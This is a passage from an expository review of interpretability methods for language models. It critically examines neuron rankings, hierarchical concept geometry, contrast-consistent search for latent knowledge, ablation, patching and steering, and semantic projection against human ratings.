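Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, so the sentences at the far end of a given direction differ between datasets. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so those at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a topic. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40.

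Outliers made the illusion worse but did not cause it. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those questions.

Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's score and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. When a pair showed a trend in all four, the trend ran the same way in every dataset more than four fifths of the time, compared with one in eight if the trends were unrelated. The words that showed steady trends most often were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", so the lasting meanings are probably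 much less specific than "questions about songs".

### Right angles between concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the output vectors that a model uses to rank the tokens in its vocabulary. They reasoned that adding a vector for "animal" to an activation should make all animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. They proved that if such vectors exist, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference "mammal" − "animal". The vectors for mammal, bird and fish should also form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). Plots of words in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, seemed to confirm both predictions.

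*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran the same code on emotion words and on five groups of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The nonsense groups gave the same right angles and simplices as the animals. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the post in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and got the same pictures from random, untrained output vectors.

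Part of the explanation is a step called *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the tokens vary equally in every direction:

*g*(*y*) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(*y*) − mean of γ)

Here γ(*y*) is the original output vector of token *y*, and Cov(γ) is the covariance over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the tokens' scores along any direction have a standard deviation of 1. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so a whitened vector has a typical length of √2048, or about 45. The typical cosine between two tokens is therefore about 1/45, or 0.022, whatever the model has learned. This is an average over all pairs, so the vectors for "dog" and "cat" can still be much closer.

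Simplices are even easier to get than rankings. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do either, so finding that category vectors form a simplex is no more informative than finding that a direction gives a ranking.

The right angle between "animal" and "mammal" − "animal" needs another explanation. If *p* is the parent's vector and *c* the child's, the angle depends on

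(*c* − *p*) · *p* = *c* · *p* − |*p*|²

The difference *c* − *p* between a child vector and its parent is at a right angle to *p* only if the child extends as far along the parent's axis as the parent does. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, *c* · *p* is about zero, so the cosine between *c* − *p* and *p* is about −0.71, far from the zero of a right angle.

Arbitrary groups of words can meet this condition simply because the parent group contains every word in the child group. In a later version of their paper, Park and colleagues use the child group {dog, sandwich, running} and a parent group that adds France, scientist and diamond. Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular with squared length *D*, and the child vector *c* and parent vector *p* are the averages of their groups' words. The three shared words give *c* · *p* = 3*D*/(3 × 6) = *D*/6. The parent's squared length,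 *p* · *p*, is also 6*D*/6² = *D*/6, so *c* · *p* − *p* · *p* = 0 and *p* is at a right angle to *c* − *p*.

### Plotting words on an axis made from them

The plots also involved *circular analysis*, which means using the same data to construct a measure and to test it. Park and colleagues computed the "animal" and "mammal" axes from lists of words, then plotted the same words on those axes. This guaranteed that the mammals would stand out on both.

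The effect is large in a space with 2048 dimensions. Suppose the whitened vectors of 100 random words are averaged and all tokens are projected onto this average. Each of the 100 words scores about √(2048/100), or 4.5, higher because the average includes a hundredth of its own vector. The other tokens average zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the random words form a clearly separate cluster at one end, although they have nothing in common. Another 100 random words would score around zero on this axis.

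A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected to both the original plots and the nonsense plots. The mammal words in the original plots had helped define both axes, so they could hardly have landed anywhere else. The nonsense plots had the same flaw, and the commenter asked why anyone would expect them to look different. The nonsense plots show that the original plots were not evidence of hierarchy, but they don't rule it out.

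One of the numerical results was also circular. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. At the final layer, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two output vectors, so it is another projection score. The researchers calculated it for the same words they had used to define the direction.

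### Better controls for the hierarchy

In a reply to the LessWrong post, Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines, but also pointed out a mistake in the replication. The replication's plot of joy and sadness used axes for sadness and for all emotions, so it could not show the direction of joy. When Park estimated the joy and sadness directions from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness" − "joy" was 0.68, so neither pair was close to a right angle. Words for joy and sadness share whatever emotion words have in common, so their directions need not have the negative cosine that the replicators expected of opposites.

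The new version tests 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. It compares the cosine between child − parent and parent under several conditions:

| Output vectors | Parent group | Words used to estimate each group | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | All | near 0 |
| Real | Random | All | far from 0 |
| Shuffled among words | Real | All | near 0 |
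| Shuffled among words | Real | Separate random 70% samples | about −0.2 |
| Real | Real | Separate random 70% samples | near 0 |

The random parents show that having many dimensions is not enough to produce the right angle, while the third row shows that nesting the groups is. The last two rows are the most informative because each group was sampled separately, so the child's words are no longer all among the parent's. For a parent with twice as many words as the child, the calculation with averages predicts a cosine of −0.24 for unrelated vectors, close to the result for the shuffled vectors. The real vectors stayed near zero, presumably because words in a real group resemble one another, so different samples give similar averages.

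Park and colleagues also tested each axis on group members they had left out when estimating it. These words scored close to the value predicted for members, while random words scored near zero. With shuffled vectors, the left-out members scored near zero too.

The controls do not address the fact that the values of (*c* − *p*) · *p* for the subgroups, weighted by size, always sum to zero. This happens because the average vector of all animals is the weighted average of its subgroups' averages. Park and colleagues used a variant of the Fisher discriminant instead of plain averages, but they describe the two as similar. The evidence for the hierarchy is therefore how close each subgroup comes to a right angle, and an average near zero over many subgroups would mean little. The right angles also disappear without whitening, so the result holds only in the rescaled space.

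The conference version of the replication, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, calls both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This is fair for the simplices and the plots, but it doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows of the table.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) take the geometry as real and study where it comes from. They observe that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. In their fit for a small tree of organisms, each additional step between two words reduces this association to about 29% of its previous value. They prove that word embeddings trained on text with this pattern separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In the organism tree, the second principal component separates animals from plants, and the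 next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

Nava and Wyart found this order in the older embedding method word2vec and in Gemma-2B's output vectors. They conclude that the geometry is real but doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the original method is also limited to single-token concepts, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players. Its method instead learns a linear map from a concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent concept's activation at a later layer.

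### A direction for what a model knows

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false. CCS needs no labelled answers. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.

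A linear probe converts the two activations into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that the texts are true. Training minimises

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could minimize the loss by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The researchers argued that truth has this consistency and that few other features in a model are likely to have it.

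Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Misleading prompts, which put wrongly answered questions before the real one, lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

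### Random probes and many good directions

CCS is usually compared with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, which makes it look better than it is. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both labelings and kept the higher accuracy. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) applied the same rule to untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

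Keeping the better of two scores explains little of this, because coin flips scored this way on 400 test questions would average about 52%. The more likely explanation is anisotropy, meaning that the activations vary most along a direction related to the right answer. CCS still beat the random probes, and a reply on behalf of the CCS team noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth.

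Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly, so CCS had not found a unique direction for truth. But 20 perpendicular directions can all reflect the same feature. If all true statements sit at (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate separates them perfectly and the coordinates are perpendicular, but there is only one difference to find. In the real activations, removing the difference between the averages for true and false statements reduced every probe to guessing. The CCS team took this as a sign that there may be only one truth-like feature.

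On new questions, the trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than always answering 0.4, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. They often called both "Yes" and "No" true, or both false. Their accuracy therefore did not come from a feature that is logically consistent on new questions. CCS was expected to find knowledge because it was supposed to find such a feature. However, one probe trained on all datasets together did about as well as separate probes, so CCS does find something that the datasets share.

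### Arbitrary features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency cannot single out knowledge. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, gives zero loss if *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. This is because the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a property or that training would find it, so the researchers tested this in experiments.

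Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains probes without labels by favoring logically consistent answers, then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering, two standard methods that ignore logical consistency, also picked up the added word. A probe trained with labels could still tell the reviews apart, so the model's representations still contained that information.

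In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer, so this result doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

The effect was weaker when Alice's opinion was implicit. In a task that involved classifying texts by topic, the prompt said that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on company texts, but the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one. The planted features show how these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on ordinary questions. Answer probability, the confound that Yu and colleagues studied,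 could cause such failures without being planted.

CCS and the first principal component also agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the consistency condition contributes little and that much of the success comes from comparing two versions of the same question. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

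Later papers also found problems with CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that its training does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a newer unsupervised method, ICM, was more accurate than CCS on three benchmarks, with 77.0% against 67.0% on mathematics problems, 90.9% against 63.0% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 68.0% against 53.0% on Alpaca. This was despite the comparison using CCS's best layer and the better of its two orientations. However, higher accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't resolve the theoretical objection, because it doesn't show which feature a method would follow when nobody knows the answer.

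### Do other truth directions generalise?

Labels settle the choice between features only for data like the training data. Some early results on other data were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), probes on middle layers generalised from easy questions to hard ones, and from contexts where the model answers truthfully to contexts where it doesn't.

Results across different tasks are less favourable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained truth probes on several tasks in three models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and found that the probes generally fail on tasks they were not trained on. Their directions resemble the BERT directions that had a meaning in only one dataset. The failed transfers are better evidence of this than the angles between the directions. The word "orthogonal" in the title overstates the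 case, because the paper applies it to cosines below 0.5, and with thousands of dimensions even a cosine of 0.4 would be a strong sign of something shared.

Generalisation also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if the direction reflected whether the words in a statement belong together, regardless of "not". Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers also worked on negated statements. The near-perfect scores on the original statements did not reveal this difference between layers.

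### What the three cases share

In all three cases, the reported pattern was in the data, but the procedure could produce it without the claimed property. Sentences at the far end of a direction resemble each other even if the direction is random. Nested groups of words give right angles even if the words are nonsense. A consistent and confident probe exists for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Repeating the original analysis would have reproduced each pattern, so the researchers had to change the dataset, the word groups or the prompts to find its cause.

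## Does changing the model along the direction prove the ranking meaningful?

Changing a model along a direction can show that the direction matters to the model's output, but it doesn't prove that the items along it are in a meaningful order. Researchers use two interventions. *Ablation* removes the direction from an activation *h* by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along the unit-length direction *u*:

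*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

If the model then does worse at a task, the researcher infers that it was using information along the direction. Steering instead adds the direction with some strength *a*:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* *u*

If steering along the direction moves the output toward the concept, the researcher infers that the direction can produce the behaviour. Neither steering nor ablation tests the order of the items. Ablation sets every score to zero, and steering raises every score by the same amount, *a*, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

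### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether a model needs a property that a probe can detect. Their method, amnesic probing, trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label. They applied it to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model could still predict the word at each position. Accuracy before removal was about 94% because the words were visible in the input.

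Removing any large part of a representation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
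| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe found the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which was right 59% of the time, but removing this information from BERT's representations did not hurt its performance on the task. A direction can therefore order items well without the model using it at that layer, although BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a Spearman correlation of about 0.09 with importance to the task, but six are too few to rule out a real relationship.

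The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing their 738 directions lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, because 738 directions are nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions.

In their second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. This control is easy to pass, because the retraining and the extra labels can raise accuracy even in an undamaged model.

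*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions in two of three cases. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 8.7% when the property's directions were removed and to 4.7% when random ones were. The number of directions removed, 779, probably explains this. Removing that many random directions leaves nothing of a 768-dimensional space, but the classifiers' directions overlap, so removing them can leave part of the space intact.

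They then tried two methods that need only one direction per label. *Mean projection* removes the difference between each label's average representation and the average of the rest. *LEACE* provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. Both passed the random control in all three cases. With mean projection, accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations and to 65.4% and 86.9% for the two sets of parts of speech, while removing the same numbers of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT's output layer therefore seems to depend on these properties or on something closely tied to them. But the estimated drop in accuracy from removing grammatical relations was 87 points with the original method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so the size of the effect depends as much on the removal method as on the model.

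### Removing a direction that separates two groups

Some studies measure how ablation changes the representations instead of the output. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs of texts for each of 17 concepts, such as deception and urgency. One text in each pair expresses the concept and the other is meant not to. The concept direction is the difference between the mean representations of the two groups of texts, and *separation* is the distance between those means divided by the typical spread within the groups. Over 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%.

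The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,552, but this mostly reflects the number of dimensions. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* notes, a random subspace with *k* of *d* dimensions captures *k*/*d* of the total on average. One random direction therefore removes about 1/*d*, and the ratio is roughly

0.663 / (1/*d*) = 0.663 *d*

That gives a ratio of 1,358 for a model with 2,048 dimensions and 2,716 for one with 4,096, even if the concept direction is equally effective in both. Henry found the same pattern in the data and advises against treating the ratio as an effect size.

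The 66.3% is also less informative than it looks. If *u* points from one group mean to the other, subtracting every activation's component along *u* makes the two means identical, so the separation at that layer must fall to zero whatever the groups are. A meaningless direction would therefore pass the test. For example, if a researcher splits 500 texts into two groups at random, the group means will differ slightly by chance. Ablating the direction between those means will remove all of that separation, while ablating a random direction will remove almost none.

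Henry measured separation at the final layer, where ablation isn't guaranteed to reduce it because later layers can restore some of the difference. In 22 combinations, all from two GPT-2 models, ablation increased separation. The comparison with random directions left out combinations in which ablation didn't reduce separation, so the finding that the concept direction always beat all ten random ones applies only to the rest. A stricter control would compute directions from pairs with randomly swapped labels and measure separation on new texts.

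Ablation also can't show whether the direction is named correctly. The "moral valence" pairs were supposed to contrast morally good texts with neutral ones, but human raters found that the second texts were morally bad. The direction still separated the groups and beat the random directions. Henry designed a test of the model's behaviour but did not run it, and does not offer the ablations as evidence about how to change a concept.

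### Testing behaviour

A change in behaviour is stronger evidence because the researcher didn't build it into the direction. It still needs a comparison with random directions, which also shifted the model's answers in SteerCheck. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled words and added either a concept vector or a random vector of the same length to the activation at one word, or added nothing. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". Each concept vector was the activation for "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average over many English words.

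| Model | Concept vector: correct position (%) | Random vector: correct position (%) | Random vector: any position (%) | No vector: any position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

Random vectors almost never led the models to the right position, and they produced about as many reports as no vector, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result. Random vectors did affect which position Llama named, however. When it named a position after a random injection, it was right 27% of the time (6.7/24.9), compared with 10% for guessing.

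The comparison favours the concept vectors. The researchers kept the 300 concepts that models located best in a preliminary test and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, but they didn't select the random vectors. A fairer test would also pick the best random vectors, or use random differences between real activations, which share the data's geometry. Even a fair test would show only that the models respond differently to concept vectors, not that sorting words along the vector for "bread" ranks them by their connection to bread.

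### Directions the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for *patching*, in which a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces its score along a direction with the score from another input.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit passes the input to the output.

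Now take the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, and patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. The scores along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)*v* = (2, 2, 0) to the first activation.
3. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

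The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although *v* doesn't include the unit that carries the signal. The disconnected unit differed between the two inputs, and patching along *v* carried that difference into the dormant unit, which changed the output. Patching either unit alone would have left the output at 1. Ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing *v* from (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), which lowers the output to 0, as removing the third unit would.

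Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop together, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to. The model should continue with "Mary". The researchers searched for directions that carry the order of the two names, so that patching would make "John" more likely than "Mary". One direction came from inside an MLP layer, a part of the network that expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it are disconnected. The other came from the *residual stream*, the running total that carries each token's vector from layer to layer.

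| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

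The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Both results match the prediction from the toy example. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, so patching can also find directions the model uses.

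In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the geometry but object to the word "illusion", arguing that good directions would also fail the test. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. But part of this direction is disconnected too, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the original effect.

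That figure depends on the direction's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and if we scale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction *v* also gives 5 after the same treatment. In a network with a single output, what remains of any direction is parallel to the output weights, so we can't use this test to tell a good direction from a misleading one. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so the toy network doesn't show whether the test works there.

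Wu and colleagues also conclude from the 4.2% of switched answers that the patch found nothing in the MLP layer. They point out that a 50% reduction in preference can be trivial, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the average preference was about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would bring that to roughly 6 to 1. This is a large change for one layer, though the model still usually gives the right answer. The two teams agree that such directions are common, so a successful patch along a ranking's direction doesn't show that the model normally uses the scores.

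### The best probe is not the best steering direction

A comparison by Sadeghi and Becker shows that steering doesn't measure the quality of a ranking, because the directions that ranked best did not steer best. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same side effect on unrelated text. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. For truthfulness, however, directions near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In a layer sweep that covered truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

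The earlier example of the Fisher discriminant shows how this can happen. The class means differed by (2, 1), the variances were 4 and 1, and the discriminant was (0.5, 1). If the values are normally distributed, the discriminant has an AUROC of 0.84 and the mean difference has 0.80. But the cosine between them is 0.8, so a step of length one along the discriminant moves an activation only 0.8 along the mean difference. The discriminant ranks better because it gives less weight to the noisier coordinate, but noise matters less for changing an activation than for ranking.

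Sadeghi and Becker found that in all six main cases this simple account predicted which directions would steer best, but it did not always predict how strongly they would steer. For sentiment, the best probes at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and a gap appeared when they used the same texts for probing and steering. The strength of a steering effect is therefore poor evidence for or against a ranking.

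### Testing the order itself

Two directions can have the same effect on a model and rank items in opposite orders. Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, and three items have activations (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 0). Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) to an activation changes the output by the same amount. But the items' dot products with (1, 0) are 1, 2 and 3, and their dot products with (1, 1) are 7, 5 and 3. Directions with no effect, like the second coordinate here, may be rare outside MLP layers, but a direction with a small effect can disturb a ranking in the same way if activations vary widely along it. An effect also doesn't confirm that a direction represents what it is named for. Yu and colleagues found that steering along a supposed correctness direction can favour wrong answers.

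To test the order, a researcher has to check whether an item's position predicts the model's behaviour towards that item. Suppose a direction is meant to rank animals by size. The researcher can ask the model which of two animals is larger, for many pairs not used to find the direction, and record how strongly it prefers one answer. The difference between the two animals' scores should predict that preference, even for close pairs such as a wolf and a goat. It should be worse at predicting answers about danger or how common the animals' names are. The researcher can then patch the wolf's score to the mouse's value and check whether the model's answers about the wolf's size change accordingly while its other answers stay the same.

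Zou and colleagues did a simple version of the first step. They computed a direction from trials in which the model named a position and trials in which it answered "none", then scored new trials that used different concepts and words. In the middle layers, the scores separated the trials by the answer the model was about to give. Because the researchers had fitted the direction to the model's answers, this result shows that the direction predicts the answer, but not that it measures some other concept behind the answer.

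Such a test also needs a baseline that uses only the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how uncertain the model is about how to begin. In Llama and Gemma, the probe was better than entropy at predicting whether the model would get a question right in any of five further attempts after getting it wrong. The probe was no better than entropy in any model at separating wrong answers that the model kept repeating from those that varied.

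Items can also respond differently to an intervention simply because some answers are easier to change. When Sadeghi and Becker steered toward "unknown", the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 2 to 5 for confident ones. Random directions had a smaller effect, but with stronger steering, they also changed far more uncertain answers than confident ones. The patching step therefore also needs random directions as a control.

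The test does not require the model's answers to be correct. If a model answers that goats are larger than wolves and also scores goats higher, that agreement is evidence that the direction tracks what the model treats as size. The ranking would still be wrong about the animals, which is a reason not to use the direction to rank real ones.

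## When do such rankings hold up?

Rankings along a direction hold up best when people often write about the concept and agree about it, and when the ranked items differ widely in it. Gender is the clearest case. But a ranking can match people's ratings and still be mislabeled, so psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a measure is *valid*, meaning that it measures the concept it is named after.

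An axis meant to rank animals by danger should agree with independent measures of danger, such as people's ratings or records of attacks (*convergent validity*). It should agree less with measures of other qualities, such as size (*discriminant validity*). It should also work for animals that weren't used to build it (*transfer*). Large animals tend to be more dangerous than small ones, so an axis that actually measures size could pass the first and third tests and fail only the second.

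### Semantic projection

*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is the published version of the study that produced the size axis described earlier. It covers 17 features and nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most categories have 50 words. The researchers chose 56 of the 153 possible category-feature pairs, partly by their own judgement and partly by asking 50 people how likely they were to describe, say, animals as large or small. They later dropped four pairs, including clothing by size, because raters hardly agreed.

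They built each axis like the size axis, from three words for each end, such as "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" against "safe", "harmless" and "calm". They then projected each item's GloVe vector onto it. Twenty-five people rated the items in each pairing on a slider from 0 to 100, with the axis's words labeling its ends. Using the same words for both makes the comparison direct, but it doesn't show whether other seed words would have given the same order.

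Grand and colleagues measured agreement by the Pearson correlation between ratings and projection scores, and by the share of item pairs that were in the same order under both, which would be 50% by chance. To test significance, they shuffled the item labels on the axis 10,000 times, fitted a normal curve to the shuffled results and compared the real result with it. They corrected the p-values for the 52 tests. The median correlation was 0.47, and the median share of pairs in the same order was 65%. Both measures were significant in 32 of the 52 pairings.

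| Feature | Categories that passed | Categories that failed, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | animals, cities, mythological creatures, professions, sports, weather | none |
| Gender | animals, clothing, mythological creatures, names, professions, sports | none |
| Wealth | clothing, names, professions, sports, states | none |
| Temperature | states, weather | none |
| Wetness | animals, weather | none |
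| Political leaning | states | none |
| Age | clothing, names | professions 0.24 |
| Intelligence | names, professions, sports | animals 0.08, cities 0.18, states 0.11 |
| Size | animals, mythological creatures | cities 0.14, states 0.35 |
| Arousal | professions | cities 0.00, sports 0.28 |
| Indoors or outdoors | sports | clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Good or bad | mythological creatures | professions 0.38* |
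| Cost | none | cities −0.16, clothing −0.09, states 0.02 |
| Speed | none | animals 0.36, sports 0.03 |
| Religiosity | none | cities 0.46*, states −0.11 |
| Loudness | none | animals −0.08 |
| Weight | none | animals 0.07 |

(An asterisk marks a significant correlation with a share of correctly ordered pairs that was not significant.)

Disagreement among raters explains only part of the failures, since the median correlation between two halves of the raters was 0.94. Missing information doesn't explain all of them either. Larger animals are usually heavier, so ranking them by size gives nearly the same order as ranking them by weight. Yet the size axis correlated at 0.67 with the size ratings, and the weight axis at only 0.07 with the weight ratings. The problem is probably the weight axis, perhaps because words like "light" and "heavy" have several other meanings.

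Other axes failed narrowly. The speed axis failed with a correlation of 0.36 over 34 animals, while the political leaning axis passed with 0.37 over 50 states.

Some of the successes look better because of how the researchers chose the items. The highest correlation, 0.94, was for first names by gender, an unusually easy test because the list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and only 10 unisex ones. In the 32 successful pairings, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, so the order among the remaining items was less accurate but far from random. People also agreed somewhat less about those items. The choice of embedding matters too, since the median correlation over all 52 pairings was 0.33 with word2vec and 0.42 with BERT.

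The ratings provide convergent evidence, and the range of categories provides evidence of transfer. The same danger axis worked for weather, professions and mythological creatures without being fitted to any ratings. There is less discriminant evidence, because Grand and colleagues did not report whether each axis matched its own ratings better than ratings of other features. However, the axes for different features did point in clearly different directions. On average, the difference between two opposite seed words had a cosine of 0.10 with another feature's axis and 0.53 with the mean of the other differences for its own feature.

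### Surveys and employment figures

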